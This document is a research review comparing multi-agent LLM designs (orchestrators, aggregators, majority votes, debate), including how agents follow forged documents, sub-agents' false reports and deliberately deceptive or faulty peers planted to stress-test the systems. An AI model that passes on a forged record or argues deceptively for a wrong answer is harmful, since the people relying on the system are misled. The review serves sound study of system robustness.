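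The researchers then compared how 18 models responded to forged documents and to a peer's assertion without evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always gave up a correct answer when shown a forged document, but never for an assertion alone. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, gave up a correct answer 8% of the time for a document and 51% of the time for an assertion. Across all 18 models, those that were better at resisting peers were usually worse at resisting documents. The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.76, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exactly opposite.

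This may be because models sensibly trust documents more than unsupported opinions, so they ignore a peer's assertion but follow a convincing forgery. The relationship isn't exact, since Llama 3.3 70B resisted both fairly well, with rates of 5% and 13%. Being able to compare records may also matter. Opus 5 followed the forged document 91% of the time in this test, but made only one error in 180 with the mixed set in Claude Code, where the genuine record was in the same folder.

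Given the correlation, a developer who tests a model against pushy peers still won't know how it will handle a sub-agent's report of a false document.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system of agents is only as safe as its weakest member. Taken literally, this means the delegating system should fail as often as the weak reader does alone. With the single note, it nearly did. The system made 20 errors and the weak reader 22 in Claude Code, and 44 and 58 in Codex. But with the mixed set, the system failed only 75 times, compared with 136 for Haiku alone, though it was still much less safe than Opus.

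With the mixed set, the system failed about as often on questions that Haiku alone had got right (18 of 44, or 41%) as on those it had got wrong (57 of 136, or 42%), so it wasn't simply repeating Haiku's mistakes either. Haiku's task had changed from choosing between two answers to summarising, as a sub-agent, what the files contain.

Some of the mismatch is probably random. When the researchers repeated runs with the same question and set-up, the two results disagreed in 13% of 3,652 pairs. Chance could therefore explain a difference such as 20 against 22, but not 1 against 75.

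A panel that votes can be far safer than its weakest member. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three models failed 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 times on one set of tasks, while their majority vote failed once in 70. The two better models could outvote the weak one, but a strong orchestrator can't do that if it hasn't read the files.

When each agent has a different job, the harm depends on which one is weak. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a five-agent software team from older Qwen models and replaced one member at a time with a weaker model. A weak engineer made the project fail, while a weak tester reduced the share of the work completed but also saved money. With several weak members, the team did worse than with any one of them, and the losses roughly multiplied.

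*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when they run alone and still form an unsafe system together. A developer therefore has to test the whole system, because its safety can't be worked out from its members' separate scores.

### Giving the aggregator the source

Wang and Mannby tried some remedies for errors in delegated reading, with 40 runs of each. Without any protection, the system made 15 errors. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut this to 3, and a warning alone that the files might be unreliable cut it to 1. When the orchestrator read the record itself, it made no errors.

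The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that a warning works better than a quotation. A warned orchestrator might also reject sound reports, which would make the warning less useful than it looks. In a separate simulation, a checking model that quoted the passage eliminated the errors of all three models tested, while one that only stated the right answer protected two of them.

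The complete recovery in the chain experiment is probably a best case, since the passages were short and stated the answer outright. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much seeing the source helps on more realistic material. Their models judged other models' output instead of combining answers, but they also had to check claims with or without the source document.

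In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't give the cost. A judge model that had only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the sources, it found that one gave a price range.

Without the documents, three judge models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% on 1,100 claims, where guessing would score 50%. With the documents, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

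Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of their ability to find errors, so an aggregator may need only the right excerpts, provided that something reliable selects them. Access to long documents helped less, raising the judges' scores on long summaries only from 68.9% to 70.0%. A plausible but wrong document increased the number of false complaints per correct answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

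Access to a record therefore helps only if the record is sound. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judge models checked whether technical documents relied on outdated standards. Given the relevant line from a correct register, they caught 47 or 48 of 48 faults, but they were following the register, and gaps in it caused them to make mistakes. Similarly, when the Codex orchestrator read the files itself, it accepted the false correction 172 times out of 180, even though the genuine record was in the same folder.

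## When reading the answers beats counting them

A majority vote can't return a right answer that most of the panel missed. Suppose the amendment in the lease did concern the flat with the burst pipe, and made the tenant responsible. Four models overlook it and answer A, the landlord, while the fifth finds it and answers B, the tenant. The vote returns A, but an aggregator that reads the fifth model's paragraph could answer B.

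But without the lease, this aggregator can't distinguish this case from the one where the fifth model was wrong. If it tends to believe lone dissenters, it will correct more wrong majority votes but also overturn more right ones. It becomes more accurate overall only if it can tell good arguments from bad.

When one peer in five is always wrong, the formula for the aggregator's accuracy implies that its rescue rate must be about 4.5 times its overturn rate to match the vote. If it overturns 5% of correct majorities, it has to rescue 23% of wrong ones. Beating the vote is easier on harder questions. If the vote is right only half the time, the aggregator beats it whenever its rescue rate is higher than its overturn rate.

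### How often a minority is right

An aggregator can pick the right answer only if some peer gave it. In the five-peer calculation, which assumes independent errors, at least one peer is right in 99% of the cases where the majority is wrong. That share is much lower in real panels.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and took a vote over 16 answers from each model. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases.

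Panels of different models may not do better. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed 1,754 questions for two rounds and then voted. The vote was right 74.3% of the time. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them. Those 175 were about 39% of the questions the vote got wrong.

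If at least one peer has the right answer in only 40% of the cases where the majority is wrong, an aggregator that overturns 5% of correct majorities has to pick out that answer 57% of the time it appears to match the accuracy of the majority vote. It could do better by working out a right answer that no peer gave.

### Training a model to aggregate

In *The Majority is not always right* (September 2025), Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model, AggLM, to do both. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, write 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, then divided the solutions to each problem into sets of eight.

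The aggregator began as a copy of the same model. It read a problem and eight solutions, with instructions to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas, and a warning that some, all or none of the solutions might be correct. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the training method, a form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely in future.

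The choice of training sets mattered a great deal. Zhao and colleagues call a set "hard" if its most common answer is wrong and "easy" otherwise. On an easy set, the aggregator can fail only by overturning a correct answer, so it learns from these sets to overturn answers rarely. On a hard set, it can succeed only by rejecting the most common answer and giving the correct one. The original data had 2.7 easy sets for every hard one, so the aggregator could earn most of the rewards by following the majority. With hard sets alone, it would rarely earn a reward and have little to learn from. The final mix had all the hard sets and half as many easy ones.

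The tests came from two American high-school contests, AIME and HMMT. This table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote of eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Trained on hard sets only | 64.2 | 46.1 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
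| Trained on all sets | 66.2 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| AggLM, balanced mix | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |

AggLM beat the vote by 2.8, 4.1, 4.3 and 5.4 points, and beat the untrained aggregator by 7.1, 5.1, 3.8 and 4.2 points. The untrained aggregator did worse than the vote on both AIME contests, so just asking a small model to read the solutions wasn't enough. The exact mix of easy and hard sets made little difference as long as it included some easy sets but not too many. Scores were similar with 5 to 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones.

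AggLM outperformed majority voting by the most when the most common answer had few of the eight votes. When most of the solutions agreed, it did about as well as majority voting.

The gains don't seem to come from extra training on mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solution-writing model on the same problems, its scores changed by −1.1 to +4.7 points and stayed far below the aggregator's. AggLM also beat the vote when the stronger Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, by about one point on each AIME contest and by 8.4 and 4.3 points on the HMMT contests.

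Each contest has only 30 problems, so a 2.8-point gain is less than one problem. The scores average many attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of luck in the attempts but not in the choice of problems. The candidate answers also all came from honest attempts by a single model. AggLM may have learned to recognise that model's typical mistakes, which would be little help against a peer that deliberately argues for a wrong answer.

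In one of the paper's examples, all eight solutions to a geometry problem were wrong. AggLM worked through the problem, hesitated because one solution gave 508, and correctly answered 510. Zhao and colleagues describe this as combining useful strategies from several solutions. But the model might have solved the problem without seeing them.

### Reading the candidates or solving the problem afresh

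*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, August 2026) tested this by having the same model either read four candidate solutions before answering or solve the problem again without seeing them. Both versions had the same limit on response length. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model without AggLM's special training, and the problems were the 60 from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

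Farmanfarmaian built 472 sets of four candidates and sorted the sets by how many candidates were right. In a third version, the model saw the candidates' answers without their working.

| Right candidates out of four | Aggregator | Fresh solve | Aggregator with answers only | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 71.0% | 96.0% |

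Problems that produce four wrong candidates tend to be hard, so only comparisons within a row are fair. When one candidate was right, the aggregator did far better than the vote, which could pick the right answer only through a tie-break. When two or more were right, the vote did better by 7.3 points, though this gap could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, the aggregator's gain on one set with a single right candidate makes up for its losses on about seven sets with two or more. Farmanfarmaian chose how many sets of each kind to include, so a developer can't learn from the experiment which kind is more common in practice.

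In the first row, the model solved 15.5% of the problems after reading four wrong solutions and 27.7% of the same problems without reading them, so reading them lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. Without this control, the 15.5% would look like a success, since a vote scores zero on those sets. The loss was only narrowly statistically significant, and about 20 problems account for it, but a rerun found a similar loss.

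The model may have copied the wrong answers, but a match doesn't prove copying, because the candidates came from the same model, which tends to repeat its own mistakes. When it read four wrong candidates and also answered wrongly, its answer matched one of theirs 84.5% of the time on AIME and 89.2% on HMMT. When it solved the problems fresh, without seeing the candidates, its wrong answers still matched them 37.1% of the time on AIME and 50.6% on HMMT.

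To test for copying more directly, Farmanfarmaian moved each candidate's answer into a separate field and changed only that field. When the field held a different wrong answer, the model gave that answer 6.8 percentage points more often than it otherwise would have, so it does sometimes copy the displayed answer, at least in this format. Hiding the answers didn't measurably improve accuracy, perhaps because they often still appeared earlier in the working. The experiment doesn't show that copying caused the 12-point loss.

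Farmanfarmaian also replaced the candidates with similar-length solutions to other problems. Accuracy was still 16.4 points lower than when the model solved the problems from scratch, even though these solutions should have been easy to dismiss. More than half of the model's wrong answers (104 of 192) matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. Wrong candidates for the right problem were not measurably more harmful than these unrelated ones.

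An aggregator can therefore do worse even without a persuasive argument to mislead it. The long prompt may distract the model, or the model may treat the task as judging solutions and do less of its own work. On the sets with no right candidate, it wrote an average of 1,737 tokens after reading the candidates, compared with 8,310 when solving the problems from scratch.

The same model could combine partial answers when the task required it. In a constructed task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong candidate. As the aggregator, the model got 76.7% of these problems right, but it got none right when it solved them from scratch or saw only the candidates' final answers. The candidates contained information that the model couldn't work out alone, as also happens when sub-agents read different documents.

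These results come from one small model, and Farmanfarmaian cut off each candidate at its first answer. A stronger or specially trained aggregator might do better with wrong candidates.

### Several samples from one strong model

The original Mixture of Agents combined six different models, and its designers credited some of the improvement to that variety. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead asked the best model six times, a method they call Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the same aggregator, combining six responses from WizardLM scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for combining one response from each of the six models. Individually, WizardLM scored 53.1% and the other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9%.

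Li and colleagues then tested over 70 panels on general knowledge, code and mathematics. The result improved when the peers were more accurate on average and when their answers were more varied, but accuracy mattered more in all three subjects. On code, a typical increase in peer accuracy was associated with a gain about three times as large as the gain associated with a typical increase in variety.

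A weaker peer can therefore do harm even if it is honest. In one test, the aggregator had already combined 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of about the same ability raised accuracy by around two points, but adding one five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points. In the five-peer vote, where each good peer is right 80% of the time, making one of them five points weaker would lower accuracy by only about 0.8 points.

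Self-MoA requires the developer to know which model is best. When Li and colleagues mixed the three kinds of question and used the model with the best overall average, two of the mixed panels beat it, though by less than half a point. Asking one model repeatedly also exposes the panel to that model's habitual mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that errors correlated at 0.80 between samples from the best model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. The mixed panel did better than the repeated samples when each had three answers.

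*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that differences in how well aggregators select answers explain the disagreement over mixing models. An aggregator that selects well benefits from a wider choice of answers, while one that selects poorly lets more weak answers through.

Ma and Zhang found little reason to include a weaker model. A vote among 16 answers from DeepSeek-R1-8B was right 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when Qwen3-30B could overrule the vote, which it did if at least five of its eight answers agreed on a different one. But a vote among those eight Qwen answers alone was right 84.0% of the time.

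### Rescue and overturn rates on the same system

Most of these studies report overall accuracy, which can't show how many right answers an aggregator gained and how many it lost. Zhao and colleagues don't report gains and losses separately for AggLM. Farmanfarmaian comes closer, but groups the candidate sets by how many candidates were right rather than by whether the vote was right.

He and colleagues counted both kinds of change on one panel. When the three models split on a question, a GPT-4o judge read their full discussion and decided whether to overturn the vote. It corrected 70 wrong votes and changed 94 right ones to wrong answers. He and colleagues also trained a small statistical classifier to make the same decision, mostly from the models' behaviour in the discussion, such as how often they changed their answers. Their counts give these rates over all 1,754 questions.

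| Who could overturn the vote | Overturn rate (s) | Rescue rate (r) | r divided by s | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 7.2% | 15.5% | 2.2 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 12.5 | +1.7 points |

With the vote right 74.3% of the time, r had to be at least 2.9 times s. The judge showed some skill, since 43% of its changes were right, whereas siding with every dissenter would have been right only 26% of the time. But it intervened too often. The classifier made about half as many rescues and still came out ahead because it rarely spoiled a right answer. Its gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose its settings using the same questions.

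Rescue rates can also vary widely between tasks. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a plain judge model as a baseline for their method, AgentAuditor. When only a minority was right, the judge found the right answer 6.7% of the time on school mathematics and 72.7% of the time on contest problems. It also overturned correct majorities 10.4% of the time on school mathematics and 16.7% of the time on contest problems.

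An AI can also correct a wrong vote without reading the models' arguments. Ma and Zhang had models write programs to compute the answer, and overruled the vote when at least six of eight programs agreed on a different one. This corrected about 12% of the wrong votes and overturned no right ones, although it changed the answers to few questions.

None of these studies included a deceptive peer. Wolf and colleagues included them, but their tests with only one could measure just the overturn rate, which was 12.2% for the Llama 70B aggregator with one opposer and the whole passage. At that rate, an aggregator on the five-peer panel would need to correct 55% of wrong votes to be as accurate as the vote, far more than the GPT-4o judge corrected.

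That comparison combines two different systems, so it doesn't prove that aggregators lose to votes when one peer is deceptive. Stan and Napoletano compared aggregators with votes directly and got mixed results. To find out why a particular system does better or worse than a vote, a developer would have to plant a deceptive peer in a panel whose honest members sometimes make mistakes, then count how often the system corrects a wrong vote and how often it overturns a right one on the same questions.

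## Orchestrated and independent committees compared

Some studies find that a system withstands errors better when a central agent coordinates the others. Other studies find that models do best when they answer separately and vote. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the main studies favouring central coordination never tested a vote among separate answers.

### One faulty agent in six systems

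Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems. Two are chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next; two are flat groups, whose agents exchange messages as equals; and two are hierarchies, in which a higher-level agent oversees agents that also talk to one another.

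The researchers made agents faulty in two ways. In one, a model rewrote the agent's instructions so that the agent kept doing its job but slipped in errors that were hard to notice. In the other, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The tasks were writing short Python programs, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old.

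Huang and colleagues found that the faulty agent lowered scores by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups and 23.7 in chains, so they recommend hierarchies. They write the drops as percentages, but these are points on a scale from 0 to 100.

This table shows which agent was faulty in each system. The scores are for the programming task, with GPT-3.5 and altered messages.

| System | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output | Score with no fault | Score with the fault | Points lost |
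|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | Code engineer | Test engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration (chain) | Coder | Tester | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel (flat) | Assistant | "User" agent | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP (flat) | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD (hierarchy) | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse (hierarchy) | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

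In these experiments, the agent that gave the final output always worked properly. The 5.5-point loss for hierarchies therefore excludes failures of the orchestrator itself, which Zhu and colleagues found to be the most common.

Further tests in the paper suggest that a fault higher up does more damage. On the programming task, Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 when the agent instructing it was faulty. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. AgentVerse got 16% of the arithmetic problems right when the solver's instructions were rewritten to make it faulty. Making the critic faulty as well lowered this to 14%, while making the planner faulty instead of the critic lowered it to 2%. None of these tests made MAD's judge faulty.

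A central agent can also go wrong gradually. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compares how systems with different structures fail. In centralized systems, the central agent's standard for checking work tended to drift out of line with what its workers were doing. In decentralized systems, agents more often got stuck waiting for one another or confused their roles.

### A judge or a second answer?

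The hierarchies also differed from the chains in how many agents did the same work. In MAD, two debaters tackle the same problem, so when one is faulty, the judge can still compare its answer with the other's. In a chain, only one agent writes the code. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that reads several versions of an answer.

The programming scores fit this explanation. AgentVerse, a hierarchy, lost as many points as MetaGPT, a chain, though it started from a higher score. Only MAD did much better than the rest. The hierarchies' low average loss also includes cases where errors raised their scores. Sometimes an injected error was so obvious that another agent asked for a correction, and the correction also fixed an older mistake.

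Huang and colleagues also built two four-agent systems that differed only in who talked to whom. In one, a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other, all four agents exchanged answers. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 36% to 30% or 28% with a leader, depending on the kind of fault, and from 28% to 20% or 16% without one. There were only 50 problems, so the system with a leader lost just one or two fewer correct answers than the other.

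Hierarchies did keep their advantage with a somewhat newer model, Llama 3.1 70B. They lost 9.2 points when the faulty agent had rewritten instructions and 20.5 when its messages were altered. In those two cases, flat groups lost 37.8 and 40.2 points, and chains lost 61.9 and 35.1.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found the opposite ranking. Across three models, flat systems coped better than chains or hierarchies with communication faults such as lost messages. The study's flat system has an extra branch that can carry evidence to the final answer. Its advantage was largest when the fault occurred as agents handed over their evidence, and small when the fault occurred before the extra branch had received any. The extra branch seems to have mattered more than whether the system had an orchestrator.

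A system may have no way to notice a wrong intermediate result if it has no duplicate to compare it with. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of arithmetic steps and introduced one fault in each run. A single model carried out every step, so the experiment only simulates a faulty agent.

When a tool failed, Claude worked out the value by hand, and all 30 runs ended correctly. When an instruction was ambiguous, 30% of runs did. None of the 90 runs with corrupted context, conflicting outputs or premature action recovered, and retrying only delayed detection. The pattern was similar with Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5.

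A wrong value in such a chain tends to spread because each step uses the previous step's result. In another test, Claude recovered from 67% of the hidden faults when it had the correct earlier value to check against, but from 8% when it did not.

None of Huang and colleagues' six systems collects separate answers and counts them. Their results show that some structures limit the damage from one faulty agent better than others, but not that a judge limits it better than a vote.

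### Error amplification of 17.2

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with several kinds of multi-agent system. They published the paper in December 2025 and later expanded it to 260 combinations of model, task and system. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every system had the same total computing budget. All the errors were the agents' own, because nobody planted a faulty agent.

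The paper reports that independent systems amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized ones. But the paper's independent system only joins its agents' outputs, without the vote that makes a panel of separate models robust. The figures therefore don't show that separate judgement produces about four times as many wrong answers as central coordination.

The 17.2 is also not a count of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated it from execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did during each run. They describe it as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. It is odd that this measure is highest for agents that don't coordinate at all, and the paper's error counts include no coordination failures for the independent system.

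We can compare wrong answers by dividing a system's failure rate by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaging their reported results equally over the six benchmarks gives about 1.14 for the independent system and 1.03 for the centralized one. A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible, because even a system that failed every task would have a ratio of about 1.8, given that the single agent failed about 55% of them.

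The trace-based factor also had no significant effect on results in Kim and colleagues' statistical model once they accounted for other features of the systems, such as efficiency.

The results by task are more informative. This table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over models.

| Task | Single agent | Independent (outputs joined) | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
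| Office work with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The centralized system clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis. On this task, one sub-agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. But the independent system, which had no check on its outputs, gained 20 points over a single agent, compared with 28 for the centralized system. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from having several agents search.

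In Minecraft, central coordination halved the success rate. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and craft an item in three steps. The orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. The budget was fixed, so messages about who should do what left less of it for the task.

The centralized system also did worse than the independent one on command-line tasks, though Kim and colleagues tested each model on only 20 of them.

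Another of their systems is more like a committee. Its three agents debate for three rounds and then settle on an answer without an orchestrator. It beat the centralized system on office work (66% to 62%), web searches (35% to 32%) and Minecraft (33% to 28%), and lost by one or two percentage points on financial analysis and software bugs.

Three newer models gave mixed results on the web searches. The centralized system scored 48% with GPT-5.2, 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The debating group scored 48%, 50% and 40%, and the system that joined outputs scored 35%, 40% and 36%. The centralized system beat the system that joined outputs with all three models, but it beat the debating group only with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

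Kim and colleagues also tried mixing strong and weak models on the web searches. Replacing one of three strong debaters with a weaker model from the same family raised scores by 2 to 6 points. In the centralized system, a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents scored 6 to 19 points below an all-strong team. The comparison is unequal because the weak model replaced every sub-agent in the centralized system but only one debater. Still, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did slightly better than the reverse in all three model families, which fits the earlier finding that a strong orchestrator can't make up for weak readers.

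### Votes, discussions and a central agent

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) did include a real vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. In the simplest condition, a program counted their first answers. In others, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own before the count, or a central agent acted as an aggregator, reading all the answers and writing an updated one in each round.

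| Method | Average score, Qwen2.5 7B | Average score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote with no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion for two rounds, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Discussion for five rounds, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote with no discussion did best with both models, and the central agent did worse than a single model. With Llama, the central agent scored lower than the vote on all seven benchmarks. With Qwen, almost all of the gap came from arithmetic and school mathematics. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the central agent 43% after two rounds. On the other five benchmarks, the vote averaged 69.1% and the central agent 68.5%.

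The mathematics results may make the central agent look weaker than it is. Choi and colleagues also tried the larger Qwen2.5 32B, which alone scored 75.7% on the school mathematics test, compared with 87.1% for the 7B version. A larger model should not be worse at school mathematics, so something other than ability, such as answer format, probably affected the scores. With the 32B model, the central agent scored 80% to 83% on mathematics, compared with 94% for the vote, and the two methods tied on a test of common-sense inference.

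The experiment used small models from 2024, and none of the peers was deliberately faulty. It shows that an aggregator can perform worse when it reads honest answers than when it counts them.

### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain the weak results of discussion. In this model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that chose that answer, including itself.

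Suppose the right answer has a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so that each of five agents is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five will give the right answer and two the wrong one. If another agent reads all five answers, and each adds 1 to the weight of the answer it gives, the expected weights become 3 + 3 = 6 for the right answer and 2 + 2 = 4 for the wrong one, so that agent's probability of being right is still 60%.

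A particular discussion can go better or worse than this. If four agents are right, each agent's probability rises to 7/10, and if only two are, it falls to 5/10. But the gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call this a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far.

Voting, by contrast, raises accuracy. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the jury theorem. If they discuss the question for one round first, the figure drops to 66.7%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five have now read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

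In the same model, if one of the five agents always gives the wrong answer, another agent can expect to read only 2.4 right answers instead of three, and its probability of being right falls from 60% to 54% after a single round. The cancelling no longer holds because the theorem assumes that the agents' average belief in the right answer matches the reading agent's own, which is no longer true.

The argument's main weakness is that its imaginary agents only count answers. Real models also read the reasons given for them, so discussion will raise average accuracy if good reasons tend to persuade more than bad ones. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their real agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, which suggests that in these tests the reasons moved agents toward right and wrong answers about equally.

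They also tried changing the rules so that agents kept an answer that matched the majority, or copied the majority 30% of the time. With Qwen, this raised the average score after two rounds of discussion from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the score from voting without discussion.

### One weaker peer in a discussion

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three models with different abilities. GPT-4o mini was the strongest, Llama 3.1 8B came next and Mistral 7B was by far the weakest. The models answered common-sense questions, MMLU exam questions and school mathematics questions. Wynn and colleagues took one vote on the models' first answers and another after two rounds of debate.

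Their results let us calculate how much harm one weak peer does with and without discussion. The table shows how many points a group of three identical models loses when Mistral replaces one of them.

| Other two models | Questions | Loss with separate answers | Loss after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common sense | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 9.8 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 5.0 | 8.4 |
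| GPT-4o mini | Common sense | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | −1.4 (a gain) | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | School mathematics | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The weak peer did more harm after discussion in all six comparisons, although the individual differences are uncertain, especially the small ones for GPT-4o mini, because each score has a standard error of about one to four points. The Llama groups show that a peer with only one vote can worsen the result of a vote by changing how the others vote.

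Discussion raised the mathematics score of a group with one GPT-4o mini and two Llamas from 88.4% to 92.8%. Across the experiments, though, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

In one example, the question was how much more likely a die is to land on a number above 3 than to land on two even numbers in a row. GPT-4o mini at first correctly subtracted 25% from 50% to get 25%. After reading the other models' answers, it gave the second even roll a probability of one third instead of one half, and changed its answer to 33.33%. It had been prompted to use the other models' reasoning as "additional advice", which may have encouraged it to defer to them.

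### Voting and consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a group of models to reach a decision. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, discussed a question. The consensus groups talked until enough members agreed on an answer, while the voting groups talked for three rounds and then voted by one of several methods.

| Questions | Voting | Consensus |
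|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries and similar puzzles (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions, by 2.8 points on average, and voting works better for reasoning questions, by 13.2 points. The 13.2-point gap comes almost entirely from two benchmarks, since the results on StrategyQA were practically equal. On reading comprehension, voting did better when the passage contained the answer, but consensus did better when it didn't. To explain the differences, they suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same statement, while voting leaves room for different lines of reasoning.

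Consensus also took fewer rounds of discussion than voting, 1.42 on average compared with 3.38, which could explain some of the gap. But longer discussions don't seem to help in general. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before a vote on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as the number rose.

Every agent had read the others' messages before voting, so these votes are not independent judgements. Neither method uses an aggregator. The most relevant result for separate judgement comes from a variation in which each agent drafted its own answer before the discussion began. This improved performance by up to 3.3%.

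### When some model has the right answer

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that uses both a vote and an aggregator. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 could each propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and any new proposal restarted the vote. The model whose answer won then read all the answers and the reasons for the votes, and wrote the final response.

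On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the group was right 87.4% of the time. The best single model, Gemini, scored 85.9%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. At least one of the four models had the right answer on 95.5% of the questions, so the group got about 8% of the questions wrong even though at least one model had them right.

Reaching 95.5% would require always knowing which model to believe, so it is not a realistic target. Even four models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 68% of the time. In about two thirds of the cases where the group missed an available right answer, only one model had it, so a plain majority vote would probably have missed it too. Tian and colleagues don't report such a vote, so we can't tell whether the discussion and the final rewriting gained or lost right answers overall.

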